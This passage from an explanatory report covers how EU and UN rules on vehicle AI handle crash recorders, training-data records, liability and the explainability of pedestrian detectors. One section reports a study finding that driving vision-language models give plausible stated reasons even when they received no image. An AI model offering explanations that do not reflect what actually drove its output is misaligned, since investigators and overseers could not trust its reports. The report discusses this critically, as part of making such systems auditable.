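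Governments want to change this. A November 2026 plan for a new working group on recorders includes more sensitive triggers, more data elements and data that survive a fire, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Progress has been slow. In June, governments and industry still disagreed about how often the recorder should sample some data, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

One proposal would add a separate record for emergency braking events. The recording interval was still unresolved in February, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026). The record would help investigators with false alarms and late braking, but if braking triggers the recording, it wouldn't cover this crash, because the system never braked.

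GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* summarises comments that propose also recording the status of the driver distraction warning and the time since it last went off. Both are relevant to fault, but they mainly concern the driver's attention. Without data from the camera, a court would still know almost nothing about why the car failed to brake.

### What an automated vehicle records

UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving will require another recorder once it takes effect. UN News (2026) reports that vehicles must have a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) so that safety-relevant data are available for oversight.

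The system stores two kinds of data, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*. Time-stamped events show when someone switched automated driving on or off, or when the vehicle left its operational design domain. Around a collision or other trigger, the system also saves continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors. TRL, a British transport research company, explains in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* that the time-stamped events can establish whether the system or a human was driving, and therefore who is liable.

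This recorder should store at least part of the perception system's input. In April 2026 the responsible UN group agreed to require visual images from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. At 45 km/h a car covers almost 90 metres in seven seconds, so the images would probably show the man leaving the kerb. The final edits in June changed the recording specifications again, but GlobalAutoRegs's summary doesn't list the changes.

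The group also agreed on a definition of "detected objects" in February. If a vehicle stores both its images and its list of detected objects, an investigator can compare them. If the man is in the image but not on the list, perception failed. If he is in both, the fault is more likely in the software that plans the vehicle's movements, or in the brakes.

The US National Transportation Safety Board had this kind of evidence after an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. She was also pushing a bicycle across a road. The vehicle's logs showed that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier movements when predicting her path. The board also found that the system's design didn't account for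 pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The test vehicle's logs were unusually detailed. Investigators would have learned little more from an event data recorder alone than that the car didn't brake in time.

If the recorder compresses stored images, the detector may respond differently when engineers replay them. End-to-end systems, in which one model does the whole driving task, may not produce a list of objects. In October 2026, Japan told the UN group on automated driving that such systems make accidents hard to reproduce and root causes hard to find, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

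The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles already require stored data to be protected against tampering, and require instructions for reading the data. A footnote in the European Commission's text recommends space for 2,500 timestamps, to cover six months of use. That is about 14 a day, which may be enough to record when the system is switched on and off but not to record detections, since a camera can produce hundreds a minute.

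### Which software was in the car?

UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to identify every version of the software relevant to an approval and to keep a register of the versions before and after each update. The register includes integrity data, such as a hash, that show whether the installed software matches the version on file.

The regulation also provides for an identification number, the RXSWIN, where X is the number of a UN regulation. For emergency braking it would be R152SWIN. The manufacturer has to change the number only when a software change leads to a new or extended type-approval. If a detector is retrained without leading to either, two cars with the same number can contain different detectors. The investigator therefore needs the software version itself, and should read it before the car installs its next update.

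The register covers software, and the carmaker decides whether to list the detector separately. The detector is a model, which is a file of numerical weights inside a software release. If the register shows only "release 7.2", the carmaker needs another record to show that this release contains detector 31. For fully automated vehicles, the EU's 2022 rules have an equivalent identifier, the R2022/1426SWIN, which also identifies the approved software but not the data behind it.

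### What Annex IV of the AI Act would add

From the training run back to the annotation guideline, the AI Act is the only EU law that specifies what to document. Article 11 requires technical documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market, and Annex IV lists the contents. They include:

- the version of the system and its relation to earlier versions
- the training methods and the main design choices
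- a general description of the training datasets, with their provenance, scope and main characteristics
- how the provider obtained and selected the data
- how it labelled and cleaned them
- the validation and test data, with dated and signed test reports

These documents would help investigate the crash. The description of dataset 12 should show that it combines two collections, and the labelling procedures should include both versions of the guideline. An attentive investigator would suspect a conflict. But Annex IV requires a description of the dataset, not a record for each frame or box. Without those records, the investigator can't tell which labels came from which version and has to check all 3,400 frames.

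According to the text reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, the July 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", provide the Annex IV information in simplified form. That is reasonable for a start-up with one product, but many specialised data and camera companies are also small, and a form that is too short could leave out details the investigator needs.

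Suppliers also hold many of the records. Article 25(4) requires providers and suppliers to agree in writing on what the suppliers will provide. This duty doesn't cover tools, services, processes or components that a third party makes public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A provider that builds on an open-source detector may therefore have only the records its makers chose to publish.

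A carmaker can use the amended second paragraph of Article 25 as a model when it negotiates with a supplier, though it can't rely on Article 25(4). The amended paragraph lists what an original provider must hand over when another company turns its system into a high-risk one: technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A carmaker that buys a detector should also ask which version of the labelling guidelines was used for each label.

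### Logs that can record a miss

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risky situations and support monitoring after sale. The Act sets detailed minimum logging requirements only for remote biometric identification systems, so makers of other systems must decide which events to record.

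This is difficult for a detector, because the software does not register a missed pedestrian as an event. A log of reported pedestrians would omit the man with the bicycle. If the system also logged boxes that scored between 0.2 and 0.5, the log would include his box, which scored 0.41. At 30 images a second, ten boxes per image and 40 bytes per box, such a log would take about 43 megabytes an hour. Saving the images, at one megabyte each, would add 108 gigabytes an hour. A developer could therefore log the scores continuously and keep images only for the seconds around a trigger.

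Two standards that cover logging were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support Article 12 and is the first part of a framework that also covers transparency and human oversight. The international project, ISO/IEC 24970, gives AI systems a common structure for recording events. Only the European standard could give a presumption of conformity. Neither is specific to vehicles, so a carmaker would still have to decide whether to log low scores.

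The Act also sets retention periods, which differ greatly:

| Rule | What companies must keep | Minimum period | Does it bind vehicle systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 18 | Technical and quality management documents | Ten years after the system goes on the market | No |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Automatic logs under the provider's control | Six months, or longer if the purpose requires | No |
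| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Approval documents and hazard analysis | Ten years after production ends | Only fully automated ones |

Article 18 requires providers to keep documents about the dataset but not the dataset itself. A provider could delete every image and still comply if it kept the description.

Article 19 would work poorly for cars even if it applied. A log that stays in the customer's car may not be under the provider's control. The Act gives deployers a similar six-month duty, but a private driver isn't a deployer, so possibly nobody would have to keep the log of a family car.

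When the Commission writes approval rules for vehicle AI, it must take Articles 11 and 12 into account, but not Articles 18, 19 or 25. It could therefore require documentation and logs without specifying how long anyone must keep them or what suppliers must provide. That would suit vehicles poorly, because they stay on the road for many years.

The UN may provide another way to cover the links that no vehicle rule covers now. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" for vehicle manufacturers, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Authorities would audit how a company manages its data, model development, testing and changes, much as they already audit its software updates. The proposal is meant to avoid re-approval of model updates, so authorities would have to rely on the audited process each time a company retrained its detector.

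The United Kingdom raised a related problem in a paper the same month. It considered whether a supplier could get separate approval for an automated driving system, which a carmaker would then install. This could avoid repeated assessments, but the United Kingdom warned of withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. An investigator could face both problems after a crash if the carmaker held the event record and the supplier held the model and everything used to develop it.

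### Why liability law makes records valuable

Member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 from 9 December 2026. It covers products that go on the market or into service after that date and treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured man can claim compensation from the carmaker without proving negligence, but he must prove that the car was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

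A pedestrian normally has no access to a detector's training records. Once he presents enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible, Article 9 allows the court to order the carmaker to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to a recital, disclosure includes new documents the company has to compile from existing evidence. A court could therefore ask for a readable account of how detector 31 was developed instead of accepting unlabelled logs.

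Article 10 eases the claimant's burden of proof. The court must presume that the car was defective if the carmaker fails to disclose the evidence, if the claimant shows that the car obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if the car breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. A recital applies the last condition to products that lack a logging function required by law, such as a driverless vehicle without its data storage system. That condition would not cover a missing annotation record, because no vehicle rule requires one.

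The presumption for complex cases may matter most for AI. If the man still faces excessive difficulty in proving his case after disclosure, mainly because of its technical complexity, he only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The carmaker needs evidence to rebut any of these presumptions. A complete trail might allow it to show, for example, that the detector reported the man correctly and that a badly repaired brake caused the crash.

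The directive doesn't require a company to create records. Article 9 covers evidence "at its disposal", so a company that never linked labels to guidelines probably can't be punished for failing to disclose the links. However, without records, the company would struggle to rebut a presumption of defect and wouldn't know which other cars had the same fault. It might still be tempted to record less, especially since a complete trail could also reveal that its engineers knew about the contradictory labels.

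Records may also have to last for many years. A claimant normally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. If engineers record an image in 2026 and the carmaker sells the car in 2029, a court could ask about that image in 2039. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be far too short for such a claim.

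The man could also sue the camera supplier, because makers of defective components are liable too. The carmaker and the supplier would then each have a reason to trace the fault to the other. Agreeing in a contract who keeps which records costs less than disputing it in court.

### Versions, hashes and lineage graphs

Engineers have good tools for recording most of the information needed to trace a failure. *Dataset versioning* gives each release of a dataset a fixed identity, so that "dataset 12" always means the same images and labels. To check this, engineers compute a *hash* of each file, a short string that changes if anything in the file changes. A common kind of hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes for a million frames take up 32 megabytes. A single hash of that list identifies the whole dataset.

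A *lineage graph* connects the versions. Each file, model or document is a point, and each processing step is an arrow. An investigator can follow the arrows back from detector 31 to guideline version 3, then forward to every other detector trained on labels made under that version. The carmaker can use the forward search to identify which other cars to check.

The entry for the training run should list the code, settings, starting weights, dataset version and random seed, which is the number that determines the order of the images and other random choices. Repeating the run with the same inputs can still produce a slightly different model because of small rounding differences between processors. The entry should therefore also include the hash of the finished weights, so that engineers can prove which model the run produced without repeating it.

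A *datasheet* is a written description of a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed the format, with questions about the dataset's purpose, contents and collection. Annex IV uses the same word. A datasheet is easier to read than a graph of a million files, but people write it by hand and may forget to update it.

These tools preserve mistakes along with correct data. A hash proves that nobody changed the label "cyclist", but the label may have been wrong from the start. If someone deletes a frame for privacy reasons, its hash remains but nobody can look at the image. A lineage graph also leaves out any untracked step, such as an engineer copying a folder, fixing some boxes by hand and uploading the result as new data. The provenance control in ISO/IEC 42001 requires a process for recording such changes, but the company decides how detailed that process is.

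In their AI Act checklist, Buscemi and colleagues classify lineage tracking, dataset versioning and datasheets as controls, which are checks on a company's procedures, rather than as tests. An assessor who follows the list confirms that the company logs its data changes, but doesn't have to try tracing anything through those logs. A simple test would be to pick 50 boxes at random from the detector's training data and ask the company which guideline version was used for each. If the company can find the version for all 50, the assessor can be 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the boxes are untraceable.

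### Which images caused the miss?

A complete trail shows that detector 31 learned from dataset 12, but not which of the dataset's million frames lowered the man's score. *Data attribution* is an attempt to identify those frames by estimating how a model's output would change if certain training examples were missing.

The direct method is to remove the examples, retrain the detector and compare the results. In this case engineers would relabel the "cyclist" half of the 3,400 frames, retrain, and check whether the man's score rises above 0.5. They should train both versions several times, because scores also vary by chance between runs. This works well once engineers suspect particular frames. Otherwise, they would have to retrain the detector a million times to test each frame.

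Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics:

change in error ≈ (1/n) × gᵀ H⁻¹ h

The left side is the change in the model's error on the crash image after removing one training frame. On the right, n is the number of training frames, while g and h describe how the errors on the crash image and the training frame change when the weights change slightly. H describes how the average training error curves around the finished model. If the result is strongly negative, removing the frame should reduce the error on the crash image, so the frame may have contributed to the failure. Koh and Liang deliberately mislabelled a tenth of the emails used to train a spam filter, then simulated a manual check of the labels in different orders. Starting with the most influential emails found the wrong labels faster than choosing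 emails at random.

The shortcut is less reliable for large neural networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) found that its estimates were often wrong for deep networks and varied with the network's size and training settings. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) came much closer to the results of retraining with a method called MAGIC, which calculates the effect of each example through the entire training run. They tested it on image classifiers and language models, not on pedestrian detectors. MAGIC requires a training run that engineers can repeat exactly and a large calculation for every output they want to explain. That is too much computation for every odd detection, but a carmaker could do it after a death.

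If 50 neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and have the same wrong label, removing any one of them from the training data changes almost nothing, so each looks harmless. Engineers therefore need to estimate the effect of whole clips, or of all the labels made under one guideline. They can do this only if someone recorded which clip each label belongs to and which guideline it was made under.

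Attribution also can't identify images missing from the dataset. If dataset 12 had contained nobody pushing a bicycle, the method would still rank its frames, and the top ones might be correctly labelled cyclists and pedestrians. Someone has to compare the dataset with its requirements to find the gap, and in this case the comparison would have missed it because the requirement also omitted people pushing bicycles.

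## How far must a perception system be explainable?

No vehicle approval rule in the EU requires a carmaker to explain why its pedestrian detector missed a particular person. The AI Act has three provisions on understanding what an AI system does (Articles 13, 14 and 86), but none applies directly to vehicle systems. The Commission must take Articles 13 and 14 into account when it writes approval rules for vehicle AI. It doesn't have to consider Article 86, which gives rights to people affected by a decision.

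### Three duties in the AI Act

| | Article 13 | Article 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Provider | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | Deployer |
| Who receives the information | Deployer | People who oversee the system | Person affected by a decision |
| What they receive | Instructions, and enough transparency to interpret the output | The means to monitor, interpret, override and stop the system | An explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements |
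| When | With the system | During use | After the decision |

The European Commission's official text of *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the system's purpose, its measured accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. For a pedestrian detector, they might include the miss rate in daylight and a warning that it rises in heavy rain. This information is useful, but it doesn't explain why the detector missed a particular pedestrian.

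The instructions that Article 13 requires are for deployers. These include shuttle companies but not private drivers, because the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* excludes personal, non-professional use. If the Commission copied Article 13 into the approval rules unchanged, most drivers would have no right to the information.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a system can interpret its output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". They must also be able to override or stop it. Emergency braking leaves them almost no time to do so. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes one second before a collision is 14 metres from the pedestrian. Oversight is even harder when the system misses a pedestrian, because it produces no output to interpret.

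Article 14 suits a driverless shuttle better. A remote operator who sees the detector's boxes drawn over the video can notice that a person at the kerb has no box. The operator needs to know what the detector has found, but not why.

### Can a person hit by a car demand an explanation?

If the man with the bicycle from the earlier example asked why the detector scored him only 0.41 as a pedestrian, Article 86 would not entitle him to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the areas in that annex, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement but not vehicles.

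Point 2 of Annex III, on critical infrastructure, covers safety components used to manage road traffic, which could include software that controls the signals in a tunnel. But Article 86 expressly excludes systems under point 2.

The man would have other problems relying on Article 86. No deployer made the decision not to brake. If a delivery company owned the car, it would be a deployer, but the detector still wouldn't be an Annex III system. Article 2(2) also exempts vehicle systems from Article 86.

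If that company dismisses a courier because a cabin camera scored their driving poorly, the camera system probably falls under the employment area of Annex III. The courier could then ask for an explanation, unlike the pedestrian hit by the same van.

Lawyers disagree about how much the courier would learn. According to *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), a paper from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, Article 86 covers the system's role in the decision, not its output. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, read it as requiring a faithful explanation of the individual output. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people must learn enough to challenge the decision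 effectively. An employer who simply followed the camera's score could hardly explain the "main elements" of the dismissal without explaining the score.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points to the right under data protection law, which covers certain fully automated decisions. The pedestrian could try to use that right, but he would have to show that the car's failure to brake was a decision about him. Asking a court to order disclosure under product liability law looks much more promising.

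### Does Article 13 require explanations of single outputs?

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The dispute is over what "interpret" means. A deployer might only need to know that 0.41 is a confidence score and that the software ignores anything below 0.5, or might also need to know why the score was so low.

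Sovrano and colleagues take the more demanding view that Articles 13 and 14 together require explanations of both single outputs and the system as a whole. Nannini, in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, likewise reads the Act as requiring providers to build explainability into their systems. Article 13 partly supports this view, because it requires the instructions for use to describe technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs.

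*The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) argues that the draft Act neither required explanation methods nor banned black-box models, whose inner workings people can't readily understand. Its test case is software that monitors students during exams. As Nannini reports, the paper shows how the software's provider could comply through documentation, instructions and organisational measures.

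The final wording supports this second reading. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". That qualifier would make little sense if every high-risk system had to have this ability. But the general duty in paragraph 1 has no such qualifier. If a person has to accept or reject each output, as a doctor might with a diagnosis, good documentation may not be enough. Nobody accepts or rejects a pedestrian detector's boxes one by one, so the case for explaining each box is weaker.

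The AI Act gives engineers little help. Seifi, Sukianto and colleagues (2025), from the chipmaker Infineon and two universities, write in *Complying with the EU AI Act* that the duties are still too abstract to turn into technical requirements. appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explanation techniques among the practices that can help providers comply with Article 13. Nannini warns that without criteria for judging explanations, companies may offer token explanations that reveal little.

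CERRE proposes leaving any further requirements to guidelines or standards for each field. That would be sensible for cars, because a detector that has a second to act raises very different problems from a credit-scoring model.

### What the standards add

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes what different groups need from explanations and which methods could meet those needs at each stage of a system's life. A team could use it to choose different methods for an engineer looking for labelling errors and a driver whose car has just braked.

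ISO/IEC 12792 covers transparency. It defines the kinds of information a company can disclose about an AI system, so that a carmaker and a camera supplier mean the same thing when they agree to exchange, for example, a description of the training data. A supplier could disclose all of this without being able to explain a single detection. Neither document gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

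The European draft standard on transparency, prEN 18229-2, could eventually define how explainable a system must be under Article 13. According to Portail Qualité, it was still in development in July 2026, as was prEN 18229-3, which covers human oversight, the subject of Article 14. Both articles refer to interpreting outputs, so the two drafts need to agree on whether a provider must explain individual outputs. If they make this optional, providers that follow them will have a strong defence for relying on documentation.

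ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a question of evidence. ISO's published contents list has headings on types of evidence, managing uncertainty, testing and safety analysis, but no heading in the first 14 clauses names explainability. A developer can still use explanations in the assurance argument, for example to support a claim that the detector doesn't need to see a zebra crossing to recognise a pedestrian. Heat maps of 200 images would give some support for this claim, but erasing the crossings from those images and measuring the miss rate again would give much more.

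### Who needs an explanation, and how quickly?

| Person | What they need to know | Time available | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Why is the car braking? | About a second | A short message or symbol |
| Developer | What do the missed pedestrians have in common? | Days or weeks | Heat maps, altered images, training records |
| Approval authority | Does the evidence support the safety claims? | Weeks or months | Test results and the assurance argument |
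| Accident investigator | Why did the detector miss this person? | Months | Replayed images, model and data records |
| Court | Did a defect cause the injury? | Often years | An expert's account in plain language |

A few words can help a driver who can't study a heat map while the car is braking. *Why Did My Car Just Do That?* (Koo, Kwac et al., 2015) tested spoken messages in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Messages that only described the action, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. Drivers preferred messages that gave the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", and drove better with them. Those who heard both drove most safely but also had more negative feelings. The messages came before the car braked, and emergency braking rarely leaves time for a warning first.

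The message "Obstacle ahead" states what the car detected but not how the model recognised the obstacle, which a developer or investigator may need to know.

### Four methods for detectors

Because a detector's weights mean little to a human reader, engineers try to explain the detector after training it.

**Heat maps** colour the parts of an image that most affected an output. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2021) developed a method called D-RISE for object detectors. For the man with the bicycle, it would work as follows:

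1. The engineer chooses the output to explain, in this case a box around the man with the label "pedestrian". If the detector missed him, the engineer draws the box by hand.
2. Software makes several thousand copies of the image and hides random patches in each.
3. The detector processes every copy. The software scores how closely its best box matches the chosen one in position and label.
4. Each pixel's heat is based on the average score of the copies in which it was visible.

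If the average score is 0.6 with the bicycle hidden and 0.4 with it visible, the bicycle makes the detector less likely to report a pedestrian. This is a useful clue for the engineer, but the map doesn't show that annotators labelled people with bicycles inconsistently. Making the map is also slow, because processing 5,000 copies of the image at 30 a second takes almost three minutes. Other methods calculate a map much faster from the detector's internal signals.

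SHAP, a popular general method, gives each input a share of the output by averaging how much the output changes when that input joins different combinations of the others. Sovrano and colleagues gave it the highest overall score of ten methods for Articles 13 and 14, at 0.84 out of 1. They based their scores on published research and their own judgement, and did not test the methods on detectors. An image divided into only 50 regions has 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion, so SHAP software has to estimate the result from a sample.

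**Concept-based explanations** use ideas that people recognise, such as "dark coat", in place of pixels. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) introduced a method called TCAV. Engineers collect images with and without dark coats and record the model's internal signals for each. They then find the direction, v, in which the signals differ between the two groups. For a new image, they calculate:

sensitivity = g · v

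g describes how the pedestrian score changes when the internal signals change slightly. A negative result means that more "dark coat" lowers the score. If the result is negative in 180 of 200 images, dark coats probably make detection harder. Engineers should repeat the calculation with random groups of images to rule out chance. The method only tests concepts that someone thinks of, so a team that forgot wheelchair users in its data may also forget to test for them.

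**Counterfactual images** show what would have to change for the detector to give a different output. An engineer might use an image generator to lighten the man's coat and find that his score rises from 0.41 to 0.56, above the threshold. However, the generator may also have sharpened his outline, which could be why the score rose.

Even a correct counterfactual can mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan and tells the applicant to save $10,000 more. She assumes that saving more than that would also work, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. With a complex model, both assumptions can be false. An engineer could similarly assume that an even lighter coat would raise the score further, or that a light coat would help other pedestrians.

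Günther and colleagues propose that providers add a card to each explanation that states the range in which the explanation holds. They designed the cards for tables of data such as age and income. For images, engineers could lighten the coats of 200 pedestrians in ten steps and count how many cross the threshold at each step.

**Uncertainty estimates** don't explain an output, but they can indicate when not to trust it. One approach is to train five detectors separately and compare their scores:

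| | Five scores | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Person B | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The averages are the same, but the detectors' scores for person B vary widely, perhaps because the training data had few similar people. The car could respond by slowing down or relying more on radar. Engineers also have to check that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct. Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) found that calibration got worse as test data moved further from the training data, so the uncertainty estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where they matter most. If all five detectors miss someone, their outputs match and the car gets no warning.

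### Do the explanations match the model?

In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested heat maps by replacing a model's trained weights with random ones. This erased what the model had learned, so the maps should have changed completely, but with some methods they hardly changed. Those methods mostly traced the edges in the image, which looked convincing regardless of what the model had learned.

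Later tests measure faithfulness more directly and cover detectors. Nguyen, Nguyen and Cao (2025), in *ODExAI*, compared heat-map methods on two detectors, YOLOX and Faster R-CNN, using two standard collections of everyday photographs. Their results for two of the methods show how much depends on the choice of measure:

| | D-CLOSE | G-CAME |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Hides parts of the image many times | Uses the detector's internal signals |
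| Hottest point is on the object | 88.5% | 96.1% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.863 | 0.549 |
| Time | 71.4 seconds | 0.54 seconds |

The faithfulness score is high if detection quickly fails when the software hides the hottest pixels and quickly recovers when it reveals them. G-CAME points at the object more often but describes the detector's behaviour less well. If a detector uses the zebra crossing to find pedestrians, a faithful map should highlight the crossing, but the pointing test would count that as a mistake. If a supplier advertises how often its heat maps land on pedestrians, that figure may therefore be the wrong measure of how well the maps explain the detector.

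The faithfulness test has a weakness too. An image with grey patches over it looks unlike anything in the training data, so the detector may fail because of the patches themselves. The photographs weren't taken from cars at dusk, so a carmaker would have to repeat the comparison on its own images.

### Do they help people find faults?

A faithful explanation can still mislead its reader. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) showed nearly 1,000 participants explanations from models that classify images. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. Article 14 requires overseers to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on AI, but a heat map on the screen could strengthen that tendency.

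Developers have more expertise and time, but explanations may still not show them a flaw they aren't already looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image models to rely on misleading clues, then checked whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. They tested methods that highlight parts of the input, concept-based methods and methods that rank training images. All were ineffective when the clue was unknown, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some of the highlighting methods also wrongly indicated that a model relied on a misleading clue. Night images from a moving car are often blurred, so a pedestrian detector could easily learn a clue of this kind.

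Explanations work better when engineers know the possible faults in advance. Seifi and colleagues built a radar system that recognises hand gestures and describes what is wrong with unusual ones. They recorded 24,000 unusual gestures of three known types from eight people, and the system correctly described 97.5% of those it flagged. A pedestrian detector can fail in far more than three ways, and there is no complete list of them.

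### Why end-to-end models make this harder

The methods above start from a box and a label. An end-to-end driving model may produce only a planned path. If the car drives towards the man with the bicycle, an engineer can ask what influenced the path, but the answer does not separate errors in perception from errors in planning. The model may have failed to detect him, or it may have predicted that he would stop.

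The duties in Articles 13 and 14 would also be harder to meet. A provider can't state how often the model misses pedestrians if the model doesn't output pedestrian detections. The provider could instead state how often the car fails to slow down for a pedestrian, but that figure also depends on speed, road layout and the planned route. A remote operator would have no bounding boxes to check against the video.

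Some developers keep intermediate outputs, so engineers can inspect what each part of the system produces. UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues presented in 2023, has separate parts for tracking, mapping, prediction and planning, but trains them together. The parts also pass internal signals to each other, so the planner may use information that the readable outputs don't contain. In other designs, the boxes drawn around detected objects are only for display, so a pedestrian's box on the screen doesn't prove that the car is taking the pedestrian into account.

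A model that imitates human drivers can also learn the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe a model trained on recorded drives in which a brake light on the dashboard is visible. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the model learns to brake when the light is on rather than when a pedestrian is in the way. Its predictions on recorded drives look excellent, but it fails when it controls the car.

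Newer driving models can describe their reasoning in words. "I am slowing down because a man is pushing a bicycle across the road" is much easier to understand than a heat map, but it may not be the real reason. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models that process images and text on more than 20,000 questions about driving scenes, and repeated the tests with damaged images and with no images. The models often still gave plausible answers, based on general knowledge or hints in the question, so an investigator who read only the text could not tell that a model had received no image.

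Developers can train a model so that its explanations match its actions. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that an extra training stage improved this consistency by 37%. A car is easier to supervise if it displays a message that it will brake and then brakes. But consistency doesn't prove that the stated reason caused the braking, since something else in the image could have led to both the explanation and the action. If the stated reason is a person ahead, engineers can test it by removing that person from the image and checking whether the car still brakes.

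### Is testing more important than explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in an article on medical AI that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. They also warn, as Günther and colleagues note, that people have to decide for themselves what an explanation means. The argument applies well to cars, because a pedestrian benefits from a low miss rate whether or not anyone understands how the detector achieves it. An authority can also repeat a test and compare the result with a limit, but it has no agreed criterion for judging whether a heat map is acceptable.

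The argument for explanation is that test data can have the same flaw as training data. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a model that recognised horses in a well-known image collection. Heat maps showed that it relied partly on a photographer's tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The test pictures had the tag too, so the model still scored well. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the model classified the car as a horse.

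A pedestrian detector could have a similar flaw. Suppose that 1,900 of 2,000 pedestrians in the test set are on zebra crossings, where the detector misses 1%. It misses 20% of the other 100:

(1,900 × 1% + 100 × 20%) / 2,000 = 1.95%

This detector would pass a 2% limit. If heat maps repeatedly highlighted the stripes, an engineer would have a reason to test the detector separately on pedestrians away from crossings, and would find the 20%. The engineer might also think of that test without a heat map, and the experiments on hidden clues suggest that heat maps often fail to reveal them.

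Whether a detector is safe enough to sell should therefore depend on test results, and explanations can help identify what to test. Explanations matter more after a crash, because an average miss rate doesn't show why the car failed to detect a particular person. The investigator should still confirm any explanation by changing the image or retraining the model. If the Commission adds explainability to the approval rules, it could require manufacturers to search for misleading clues and submit their tests of each one they find. An authority could check those submissions far more easily than a heat map for every detection.

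## Must a pedestrian detector work equally well for everyone?

No EU law or vehicle rule requires a detector to find children as reliably as adults, or people with dark skin as reliably as people with light skin. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for such differences and reduce them, but it doesn't limit how large a difference may remain, and it doesn't apply directly to vehicle systems. Researchers have found that detectors are much less reliable at finding children than adults. The evidence that they are less reliable at finding people with dark skin is much weaker than press reports suggest.

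### What Article 10 requires on bias

Paragraph 2(f) requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Paragraph 2(g) requires them to take appropriate measures to "detect, prevent and mitigate" these biases.

Health and safety is the most important of these grounds for a pedestrian detector, because a detector that misses children more often than adults endangers them whether or not a court would call it discrimination. EU discrimination law mainly covers work and access to goods and services, and a pedestrian isn't the carmaker's customer. The duty also extends beyond traits such as age and ethnic origin. For example, missing people standing still more often than people walking is a bias that affects safety.

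Paragraph 2(f) singles out systems whose outputs influence their later inputs. This can easily happen if a company uses its detector to choose which frames to label. Annotators never see the children the detector misses, so the next dataset has too few of the kind of children it already detects poorly.

To "mitigate" a bias means to reduce it, so a provider could comply with some gap remaining. Vehicle rules don't limit the size of that gap either. The official emergency braking test uses a child dummy, so a detector that couldn't detect children at all would fail. But a test with one dummy in daylight can't show whether the detector misses 5% or 25% of real children.

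### What the bias standards add

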